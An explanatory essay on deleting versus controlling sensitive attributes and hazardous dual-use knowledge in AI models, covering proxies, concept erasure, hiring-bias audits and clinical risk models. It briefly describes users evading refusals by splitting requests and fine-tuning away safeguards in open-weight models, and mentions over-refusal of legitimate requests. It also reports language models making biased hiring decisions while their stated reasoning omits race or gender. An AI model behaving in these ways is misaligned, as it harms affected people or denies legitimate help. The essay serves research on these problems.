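# Necessary but dangerous information in AI models: deletion or controlled use

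## What does it mean for information to be both necessary and dangerous?

An AI model uses facts supplied about the case at hand and facts it learned in training. Some of this information makes the model better at a legitimate job but also gives someone the means to do harm. Fairness researchers ask whether a model that informs decisions about people should receive a *sensitive attribute*, a fact such as race or sex that is a legally or morally suspect basis for treating people differently. Misuse researchers ask whether a model should contain *hazardous knowledge*, which would materially help someone cause serious harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. The two broad policies in both fields are *deletion*, which keeps the information out of a model or removes it, and *controlled use*, which leaves the information in and limits which decisions, outputs or users it may serve.

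Information can be more or less necessary to a task. Lacking one fact rarely makes the task impossible. More often it makes the work worse, and people disagree about how much worse.

### A hospital and a laboratory

Imagine a hospital with a model that estimates each patient's chance of developing heart disease within ten years. Doctors use the estimate to decide who should take a preventive drug. The model receives age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking status, and the hospital has to decide whether to include race as well.

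Real risk calculators differ on this point. *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations* (Ching, Mohamad and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations leave race out but include an optional index of neighbourhood deprivation based on the patient's postcode. Singapore's score has separate columns for different ethnic groups. European guidelines suggest multiplying the finished score by a factor for ethnicity, such as 1.7 for people of Pakistani origin and 0.7 for people of Chinese origin. If two men have identical readings and an unadjusted risk of 5%, these factors raise the Pakistani man's risk to 8.5% and lower the Chinese man's to 3.5%. A hospital that prescribes the drug at 6% would then give it to the first man and not the second, solely because of their ethnicity.

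Whether that is good medicine depends on what the factor captures. If it tracks a real difference in risk, ignoring it leaves the first man untreated when he needs the drug. But as the review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* points out, race may be standing in for poverty, discrimination or other unmeasured conditions, in which case the prediction reflects those conditions rather than anything intrinsic to the patient. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a work of welfare economics, reports the criticism that many race-adjusted tools steer attention and resources towards white patients. It also raises a difficulty with removing race, since nobody knows how much accuracy in their own predictions patients would give up to reduce such disparities.

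A virologist developing a vaccine might ask a large language model, "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this question as an example. A vaccine designer needs the answer to choose a target, but someone who wants to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it could use the same answer. That person could get it by splitting a request that any assistant would refuse into a series of ordinary-looking questions. Wybitul argues that the text of such a question is not enough to determine whether answering it is safe, because that depends on who is asking and why.

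Knowledge of this kind is usually called *dual-use*, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. This assistant also has a real counterpart, GPT-Rosalind. In its May 2026 announcement *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers the model to vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence and public health.

### Inputs and weights

A model uses numbers called *weights* to turn an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training for a general-purpose model. In *pretraining*, which takes weeks or months, the developer runs the model through billions or trillions of examples to give it a broad base of information. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen body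 of material to make the model better at a particular job or change how it behaves. *Inference* is the use of the trained model to produce an answer from an input, such as a question or a patient's record.

Race reaches the hospital's model at inference, as one entry in a patient's record. If the model is a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, its prediction has the form

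risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × blood pressure + … + bᵣ × race.

The b's are the weights. They contain a general rule for how much each fact changes the risk, but no information about the next patient's race. Deletion can be very simple in such a model. UTICalc, a calculator that doctors use to estimate the chance of a urinary tract infection in small children with a fever, included race as one of its five yes-or-no inputs when it was introduced in 2018. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes how UTICalc's developers replaced race in 2022 with two other facts, whether the child had had such an infection before and how long the fever had lasted.

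With the virology assistant, by contrast, the information that matters is already in the model's weights, and the user's question is short and contains nothing secret. A language model has billions of weights, with no entry marked "virology" that a developer could delete. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes knowledge from capability. A piece of knowledge, such as a single fact, may be fairly local, but a capability comes from many pieces working together, some of them harmless on their own. Even after a developer removes the dangerous facts, the model may still be able to piece together the dangerous procedure from what remains.

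The distinction between input and weights is not perfectly clear. The weight bᵣ stores a small amount of knowledge about how disease differs between groups. And a user of the virology assistant can paste a hazardous paper into the conversation, which supplies the information as an input no matter how carefully the developer has removed it from the weights.

### What deletion and controlled use cover

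The most familiar kind of deletion is dropping an input, though a model may still be able to partly infer the missing fact from *proxies*, other permitted facts in the record. A more invasive kind targets the patterns of activity, or *representations*, that an input produces inside a neural network. A developer can try to erase the ones that carry the unwanted information. Barez and colleagues describe methods that look for the neurons most involved in a piece of knowledge and then silence them.

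A developer can act before or after training to keep knowledge out of a model's weights. *Pretraining data filtering* removes chosen documents from the training material. This is difficult, as Bengio and colleagues note, because the datasets are enormous and multilingual, filters make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful often depends on context. *Unlearning* changes a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge, ideally leaving everything else unchanged.

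Controlled use also takes several forms, and in the hospital it can mean allowing influence along only some causal routes. Suppose race and recorded heart disease are correlated partly because blood pressure differs between groups, and partly because some groups have had less access to diagnosis. The hospital might accept the influence that runs through blood pressure and block the influence that runs through past access to care. A cause's influence along chosen routes is called a *path-specific effect*. This approach is sound only if the hospital has drawn the routes correctly and can defend its choice of which to allow.

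The limits on the virology assistant cover both what it answers and who can use it. *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline certain requests without removing its knowledge. Output checks are separate programs that block inputs or outputs that look harmful, and they also leave the model's weights unchanged. Both rely on the text of the conversation, which a dishonest user can fake. Wybitul therefore proposes access by user. Basic biology would stay open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR would require proof of identity, and the question about surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* takes a similar approach, requiring organisations that want the less restricted service to say who they are and what they plan to do with it.

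The common safeguards for language models fail in different ways. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) sorts them by what they change. Refusal training changes outputs, and its typical drawback is *over-refusal*, where the model declines legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. Unlearning changes weights and may damage neighbouring knowledge. Filtering changes the training data and removes material that honest users may need. Lee and colleagues argue that all three rest on the mistaken premise that a model is safer when hazardous knowledge is less accessible to it. Their argument is contested, and much of the case for controlled use depends on it.

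The boundary between deletion and controlled use can blur. According to Barez and colleagues, many unlearning methods mask a capability but leave most of the underlying mechanisms intact, so in practice they are closer to refusal than to deletion. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe an ideal in which separately trained models each lack different knowledge, and each user gets the one that fits their work. This would be a form of controlled use built from models that are each a product of deletion. The researchers consider it far too expensive to do directly, because every combination of permissions would need its own training run.

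### Who does the harm

The two cases differ most in who acts on the information. A heart-disease estimate does harm mainly when the hospital uses it to withhold a drug from someone who needs it or to prescribe one to someone who does not. Anderson and colleagues stress that clinicians weigh a prediction against other things, such as the patient's preferences and the cost, and do not always follow it. So a model that performs equally well for every group can still lead to unequal decisions, and equal decisions can still lead to unequal health.

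Harm may follow even if the developer of the virology assistant does nothing wrong, because it is a user who carries out the dangerous act, somewhere else, and harms people who never used the system.

This changes what "control" can mean. A hospital that limits how race may count is restraining itself. It has the records and can audit its own decisions, and a regulator or a court can demand to see them. The law also has a defence of *business necessity* for practices that the job requires but that burden one group more than others. Nobody is trying to trick the heart-disease model into revealing a patient's race. The developer of the virology assistant is trying to restrain strangers, a few of whom will lie about their purpose, rephrase their questions and look for gaps. A rule that works well enough among people who mostly mean to follow it may do little to stop someone who is trying to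 evade it.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some objections to using race in medicine do not depend on any decision made with it. Ching and colleagues report that the American Heart Association left race out of the PREVENT score partly out of concern that including it would reinforce the idea of race as a biological category. Only deletion addresses that concern, since limits on how the score is used would leave race in it. Ching and colleagues also see a danger in disregarding race entirely, which may hide the effects of racism on health. Controlling access by user, meanwhile, carries some of the same risk of unfair decisions found in medicine, because a developer must decide who counts as a legitimate virologist. Wybitul concedes that a scheme based on certificates could shut out honest researchers in countries that do not issue them, and that linking real names to questions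 creates a risk of surveillance.

### Who holds the weights

Most kinds of controlled use assume that someone keeps control of the model. This is reasonable for a *closed* model, because the developer holds the weights on its own machines. Users send questions and receive answers, and the developer can add a filter, close an account or repair a fault for everyone at once. Lee and colleagues build their method for this setting and explicitly exclude attackers who have the weights.

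An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download and alter. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers can study such a model closely, groups that could not afford to train one can adapt it to their own language or speciality, and a hospital or laboratory can run it without sending confidential data to another company. But anyone who downloads the model can also leave out the output filter and fine-tune away the refusals. The developer cannot recall the copies, and verified access offers no protection once the weights are public. For an open-weight virology assistant, the realistic protections are therefore those built into the weights. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) treats resistance to tampering as a condition of any effective safeguard. The Institute, a British government body, notes that specialised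 biology models are usually released with open weights.

Some models fall between open and closed. Their developers keep the weights but let customers fine-tune the model through an online service, so an attacker can fine-tune it as well as ask it questions. A closed model also stops being closed if someone steals its weights.

### What to compare

The value of any of these measures depends on how much harm it prevents, how much less useful it makes the model, and how easily someone can undo it.

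For the virology assistant, researchers usually estimate the first two with test questions. Lee and colleagues define safety as the share of the original model's accuracy on hazardous questions that is lost, and utility as the share of its accuracy in a neighbouring, harmless subject that remains. They combine the two in a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low. This is convenient for ranking methods, but it weights safety and utility equally, and someone who fears an epidemic may care more about safety. Test accuracy is also a rough proxy for real harm, which depends on whether a malicious user could have found the answer elsewhere and could have acted on it. The tests also miss how lost usefulness affects people. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers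 with beneficial aims.

In hospitals, even the first standard is in dispute. Under one common test, *equal opportunity*, the model must catch the same proportion of true cases in every group. Anderson and colleagues prefer to compare how patients in each group fare after the doctor acts, weighting each possible outcome by its probability and value. The lost usefulness, in missed diseases and unnecessary treatments, is easier to name, though perhaps not to measure.

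The cases differ most on the third standard. The hospital can put race back into its formula whenever it likes, so policy and oversight have to keep it out. Hazardous knowledge raises the question of *tamper resistance*, which is how much data, computing power and skill it takes to undo a safeguard by further training. To measure this, Roland and colleagues test a model on the forbidden subject, fine-tune it on a small fixed sample of material from that subject, and test it again. A model that had merely stopped showing the knowledge should recover quickly, while one that never acquired it has to learn it. They say the sample represents an attacker with limited means, and expect that with much more data or computing power even a model trained on filtered data would gain part of the knowledge it lacks.

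## Does removing a sensitive attribute stop a model from using it?

Removing a sensitive attribute from a model's inputs usually does not stop the model from using it. Fairness researchers call this approach *fairness through unawareness*. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) defines a model as following this rule when Ŷ = f(X), where Ŷ is the prediction and X is the person's permitted features. The sensitive attribute, Z, never enters the formula, but the definition places no limit on the predictions themselves.

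### How the attribute comes back

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Its managers interviewed 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The employer trains a model on these records to predict who gets an interview, leaving out each applicant's group but keeping their postcode. In this city, 90% of group A live in the north and 90% of group B live in the south.

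The north then has 450 applicants from A and 50 from B. The managers interviewed 270 from A and 15 from B, or 57% overall. In the south they interviewed 30 of the 50 from A and 135 of the 450 from B, or 33%. These two percentages are all the model can learn from a postcode. If the employer now interviews everyone who scores above 50%, it interviews every northerner and no southerner, which means 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The gap between the groups grows from 30 percentage points under the managers to 80 under the blind model.

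Several weak proxies can also combine into a strong one. A northerner in this example is nine times as likely to come from A as from B. If she also belongs to a club that is four times as common in A, and club membership is unrelated to postcode within each group, the odds that she comes from A rise to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%. A model can learn to use such a combination without anyone intending it. When past decisions depended on the group, any combination of features that tracks the group will help the model predict those decisions.

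*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls such combinations *redundant encodings*. Its example is online advertising, where months or years of browsing may reveal a person's sexual orientation even after he has deleted it from his profile. It also cites an informal study that used the stated preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

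How easily a removed attribute can be recovered depends on the attribute and the data. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examines German résumés written by language models. Gender was still easy to recover after the researchers anonymised the text and made its wording gender-neutral, while ethnicity was only weakly recoverable. One of the words that indicated gender was *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a skilled worker. Résumés written by real people may reveal more or less, since their phrasing differs from a language model's.

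Removing a sensitive attribute still has some value. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, says that removal reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient because other features can act as proxies. Removal also matters legally, since using a protected trait as an input can count as disparate treatment.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues start from how people fare under a decision rule, whatever its inputs. Their alternative, *fairness through awareness*, requires the rule to treat two people alike to the extent that they are alike for the task. Someone must first supply a distance d(x, y), from 0 to 1, for how much applicants x and y differ in ways that matter to the job. The decision rule M gives each applicant a probability for every outcome. The condition is

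D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x and y,

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. With only two outcomes, interview or rejection, D can simply be the difference between the two applicants' chances of an interview.

If two applicants, Amina and Ben, are at a distance of 0.1 and Amina has a 70% chance of an interview, Ben's chance must be between 60% and 80%. A sharp cutoff that always interviewed Amina and always rejected Ben would put their chances 1.0 apart and break the condition, so the rule has to use some randomness near the borderline. If their distance were 0.9, almost any treatment of Ben would be allowed. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition but is useless to the employer. Dwork and colleagues therefore choose the rule with the smallest expected loss for the employer among those that satisfy the condition. Linear programming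 can find this rule efficiently.

The distance between two people may be wrong unless whoever sets it knows which group each belongs to. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. If Amina is a minority engineer and Ben is a majority finance graduate, and both were among the best in their year, an employer looking for talent should regard them as close. But a distance based only on degree subject would put them far apart and put Ben next to a weaker finance graduate from Amina's group. An employer who always picked finance graduates might interview equal shares of both groups and still choose the wrong people from the minority.

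The employer still does not need to see the attribute. Dwork and colleagues distrust the company that wants people classified, so they have a separate party hold the data and do the classifying. The company only states which errors harm it most. The sensitive attribute can then be used to compare people without reaching the party most likely to abuse it, which makes this a form of controlled use.

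The main objection is that nobody supplies the distance. Dwork and colleagues concede that one of the hardest parts of their framework is justifying the assumption that a distance is available. They reply that institutions already rely on rough versions, such as credit scores or the mix of grades and test results that a university uses for admissions. They want these to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the distance in most cases.

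Other researchers have tried to work without a full measure of similarity. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) assumes that a developer can ask for only a limited number of distances between people, perhaps from experts. A sample of pairs cannot guarantee fair treatment for every pair, so its method offers a weaker guarantee, which Kilbertus describes as covering many overlapping subgroups. Kilbertus also mentions work in which a regulator cannot define similarity but recognises unfair treatment when they see it. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) cites a proposal by Ilvento that relies on a human arbiter.

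These replies make the distance easier to obtain, but they still depend on human judges, who may share the prejudice the distance was meant to exclude. Still, people can see and dispute a published distance, which is hard to do with a weight inside a model. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, raise a problem that even a perfect distance would not solve. A judge who denies parole to every defendant treats them all alike but still wrongs many of them.

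### Seen in training, hidden in use

Some developers want to compromise by using the sensitive attribute to train the model but withholding it when the model makes decisions. The attribute lets them measure the gap between groups and penalise the model for it during training. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods *disparate learning processes* and argue that they combine the drawbacks of using the attribute and of removing it.

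Lipton and colleagues' theory concerns a single goal, bringing the acceptance rates of two groups closer together with the least loss of accuracy. Suppose a university estimates each applicant's chance of success from all the available facts, including group membership. To narrow the gap with the least loss of accuracy, it would admit the rejected members of the disadvantaged group who came nearest to the cutoff and turn away the members of the other group who only just passed it, which amounts to setting a separate cutoff for each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that a model without the attribute can never be more accurate than this method at the same acceptance rates, and can match it only by making the same decisions.

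Removing a sensitive attribute from a model's inputs may not change its decisions. If the permitted features X fully determine the attribute Z, so that Z = g(X) for some function g, then any rule f(X, Z) can be rewritten as f(X, g(X)), which makes exactly the same decisions without receiving Z as an input.

Real features usually reveal the attribute only in part, which has odder effects. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past employers had hired purely on work experience. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The researchers then applied an existing disparate learning process to equalise the hiring rates, and it nearly did so by favouring long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience were rejected, although they would have been hired under the old rule,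 and several long-haired men with too little experience were hired.

Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large American university. Men and women had been admitted at rates within 1% of each other, so the researchers added discrimination by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. They trained one ordinary model on the altered records and another with the disparate learning process. The remaining features were poor clues to gender. A model built to guess gender from them would have ranked a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59% of the time, where 50% is chance. The disparate learning process still relied on those clues. It rejected 43 applicants whom the ordinary model admitted, including five women whose records looked typical of men. Many of the applicants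 it helped were men whose records looked typical of women.

The ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The disparate learning process raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate cutoffs reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and roughly 100% if the university accepted a further loss of less than 1% in accuracy. Separate cutoffs had only a tiny advantage at equal accuracy in this experiment, and the stronger arguments for them are that they can reach full parity and that they keep the order of merit within each group. The difference was larger on a public dataset about income, where the ratio was 29% for the disparate learning process and 52.9% for separate cutoffs at the same accuracy.

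The proofs assume that the university knows everyone's true chance of success, which it never does, and they cover only one standard of fairness, equal acceptance rates. Within those limits, later mathematics supports Lipton and colleagues. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) study the most accurate blind predictor whose predictions have the same distribution in two groups. They prove that it depends only on the best ordinary prediction from the permitted features and a measure of how strongly those features point to one group or the other. The best blind predictor therefore estimates the attribute it does not receive, and in general it reorders people within their own group.

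### Erasing an attribute inside the model

Erasing the attribute from a neural network's internal representations also covers proxies, because it targets information about the attribute whatever its source. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such method, least-squares concept erasure, with an exact guarantee.

The guarantee is about *linear* predictors, which multiply each number in the representation by a weight and add up the results. Belrose and colleagues prove that such a predictor can do no better than a constant guess at the attribute if, and only if, the average representation is the same in every group. Their method enforces this with the formula

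r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average representation. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts what P picked out. No other edit of this general type achieves the guarantee with a smaller change to the representation.

Groups with equal averages can still differ. For example, one number in the representation might be 0 for all women, −1 for half of men and +1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove and no linear predictor can use the number to infer gender. But a nonlinear predictor, such as a neural network, can identify everyone's gender by squaring it. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any edit can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying useful information, unless the developer knows in detail how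 the data arose. Nonlinear erasure methods exist, but *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the guarantees of earlier ones as limited. With the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the attribute becomes steadily harder to recover as the developer keeps fewer dimensions of the representation, so stronger protection means discarding more of the other information it holds.

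Even for linear predictors, the guarantee doesn't ensure that a classifier works equally well for men and women. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations that BERT, an early language model, produced for short biographies, then used them to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

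*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a result that may explain this. LEACE makes the averages for all men and all women equal, but this does not make them equal within a group such as nurses. The paper's example is a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, against 20% of those without. A score that averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for healthy ones, with or without a tube, will then average 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for the rest. To make those averages equal, an eraser must either remove the difference between collapsed and healthy lungs, which ruins the score, or create a difference between patients with the same diagnosis, which reveals who has a tube.

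He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever the task and the attribute are associated. In their experiments on real X-rays, LEACE passed a common audit, in which an attacker who saw only the edited representations did worse at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. Yet the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues propose a variant that equalises averages within each diagnosis and recovers most of the usefulness that LEACE removes. The variant deliberately leaves in whatever the diagnosis reveals about the tube.

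### Race and gender in language-model hiring

An attribute can remain recoverable without affecting any decision, so it also makes sense to test the decisions directly. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models that screened résumés. They gave each model real IT résumés, changing only the name to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt also included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

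The instruction worked in a bare version of the task, where interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in the four open-weight models. The researchers then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. The gap grew from 2 to 11 points in one open-weight model, Mistral Small 24B. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever a gap appeared, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from one company's description made little difference.

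Removing names from résumés did not remove the models' bias. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés, using either historically Black institutions (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly white ones (Georgetown and Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Their written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

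Karvonen and Marks then edited the open-weight models' internal activity. For each layer they averaged the representations of inputs that signalled one group, did the same for the other group, and took the difference as a direction u. They also found the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction. As the model read a résumé, they replaced each representation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

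which moves it to the midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to u alone. This brought the gaps down to under 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 in all of them. It also worked on the college résumés, although the researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of invented scenarios. That is their best evidence that the models were reacting to race and not to the colleges' prestige.

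The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Setting the direction to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so an employer who rents a closed model cannot apply it. Karvonen and Marks used the tools of deletion to stop race and gender from affecting a decision. They did not try to make either attribute unrecoverable, and they say that the model may keep its general concepts of both. The tests covered only two races and two genders, and mostly left out job descriptions.

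*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a newer audit, found that the direction of bias varied between models. It tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black candidates, of up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. That is encouraging, but the audit used only one prompt, and Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no bias until they changed theirs.

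The answer also depends on what the model has to produce. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) tested five mostly older models on estimating salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in matched male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and in stereotyped descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A further test on 300 of the résumés, using four of the models, varied the descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns. Male names, titles and pronouns raised the estimate in three models playing the recruiter and in one playing the expert. The male-typed descriptions raised it in all four models in both roles, and they would remain after an employer removed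 every name and pronoun.

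## Who gains and who loses when a relevant attribute is left out?

Hiding a sensitive attribute can also hide information a decision needs. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and a disease will strike 4% of A and 8% of B. A doctor who knows which group each person belongs to can estimate their risk as 4% or 8%, but without the group or any other clue, the doctor must estimate everyone's risk as the average, 6%.

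The effect of hiding the group depends on the risk threshold for treatment. If a preventive drug is worth taking when the risk is above 7%, the first doctor treats everyone in B and the second treats nobody, so the 80 people in B who will fall ill go without the drug. If the threshold is 5%, the harm falls on A instead, because the second doctor gives the drug to 1,000 people whose risk is too low to justify it. At 3%, both doctors treat everyone, so hiding the group changes no decision, although the 6% estimate is still wrong for both groups.

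The loss at the 7% threshold is also smaller than it looks. That threshold implies that the side effects and expense of treating 100 people equal the benefit of treating 7 people who need the drug. Treating all of B would therefore reach 80 people who need it, but the side effects and expense would offset the benefit to 70 of them. When the group is hidden, B loses a net benefit equivalent to 10 successful treatments.

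### Follow-up after bowel cancer

Real patients' records contain proxies for race and many other clues to risk, so the effect of hiding race has to be measured. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer in a Southern California health system. Doctors can use predictions of recurrence to decide how closely to monitor a patient. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of white patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

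The researchers built four models from the same clinical facts, such as the tumour's stage and the number of affected lymph nodes. The race-neutral model left out race and ethnicity. The race-sensitive model added them and let their effect vary with the cancer's stage. In the interaction model, race and ethnicity could change the effect of every other fact. The stratified version used a separate model for each racial or ethnic group.

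The race-neutral model's predictions were accurate on average but poor for Black patients. The calibration slope for Black patients, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as real ones, was 1.51. The model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Adding race lowered the slope to 1.09.

Khor and colleagues then flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 5%. They chose a low threshold because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. The table gives the results for the race-neutral model first, then the race-sensitive one.

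| Group | Recurrences missed | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

False alarms are the share of patients without a recurrence whom the model flagged. Net benefit is the number of recurrences caught minus one nineteenth of the number of patients wrongly flagged, expressed as a share of the best possible score. The 5% threshold implies the weight of one nineteenth.

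With race in the model, more patients from every minority group crossed the 5% threshold and fewer white patients did. The model caught more recurrences in the minority groups but also raised more false alarms. The gap in false alarms between the best and worst groups grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points, while the gap in missed recurrences shrank only from 8.9 to 7.6. Net benefit fell for white and Black patients and rose for the other two groups. Flagging every Hispanic patient would have scored 67.5% for that group, better than any of the four models.

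Many of these differences rest on very few patients. About 120 of the 937 Hispanic patients had a recurrence, so the fall in missed cases from 12.0% to 9.2% amounts to three or four patients, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The groups were also too small for the more elaborate models, which ranked patients less accurately. Those models narrowed the gap in missed recurrences, to 2.6 points for the model with interactions and 1.2 for the separate models, but their gaps in false alarms were even wider.

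Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race can lead to worse care for minority patients. Their calibration results support this better than their net benefit figures, which were slightly worse for Black patients when the model included race.

### Better estimates, similar decisions

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, examined how much patients gain from a more accurate risk estimate. They studied three decisions: prescribing statins when the risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 7.5%, offering preventive drugs when the risk of breast cancer exceeds 1.67%, and offering a scan when the risk of lung cancer exceeds 2%. For each disease, they took an established model that uses race and assumed it was correct. They made a race-blind version by averaging the model's predictions across racial groups, weighting each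 group by its share of the people who have the same other risk factors.

They set the benefit of treating or screening someone who has or will get the disease at 1, and the cost of treating or screening anyone at c. A person with risk r then gains r − c on average, so the threshold for treating or screening is a risk of c.

The blind estimates were often badly off. They were too low for Black patients' risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, for example, and too high for Asian patients' risk of breast and lung cancer. Yet using race added little benefit:

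| Disease | Benefit of the blind model, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit from using race | Same decision either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 388 | 2.0 | 98% |
| Breast cancer | 11 | 0.49 | 97% |
| Lung cancer | 158 | 1.76 | 95% |

No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any disease. Most people were far enough from the treatment threshold that a better estimate did not change their treatment. Those whose treatment did change were close to the threshold, where treatment does little net good. A patient with a true risk of 8% and a race-blind estimate of 7% would not get a statin, but the expected loss is only 0.5 percentage points.

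Rationing makes such mistakes more harmful. Suppose there are only enough statins for people with a risk above 12%, about a quarter of the population studied. A patient with a true risk of 13% and a blind estimate of 11% goes without a drug worth 13 − 7.5 = 5.5 points to them, eleven times as much as in the previous example. Coots and colleagues estimate that under this cutoff, using race would add about 80 per 10,000 to the 533 that Black patients gain from the blind model.

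The main weakness of these figures is that they depend on the models with race being correct. For cardiovascular disease, the researchers used the 2013 pooled cohort equations. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) tested those equations on 298,276 patients and found that they substantially overestimated risk in every racial group. Coots and colleagues also warn that recorded disease may differ between groups because doctors diagnose some groups less often. A model that uses race would then learn the gap in diagnosis as if it were a gap in disease.

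Many decisions can change with little effect on outcomes. In a test by Anderson and colleagues, the advice on whether to take a urine sample by catheter changed for many children after the developers of the infection calculator UTICalc replaced race as an input. Among 112 Black children, the advice changed from no to yes for 27 and from yes to no for 7. Among 180 other children, it changed from no to yes for 8 and from yes to no for 35. The new version came closer to catching the same share of infections in each group, but the average expected value of the outcomes only moved from 0.9504 to 0.9499, on a scale where higher is better. The researchers based those values on the money that insurers or families would pay, so the comparison may miss other harms, such as a child's distress.

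### Choosing whom to help

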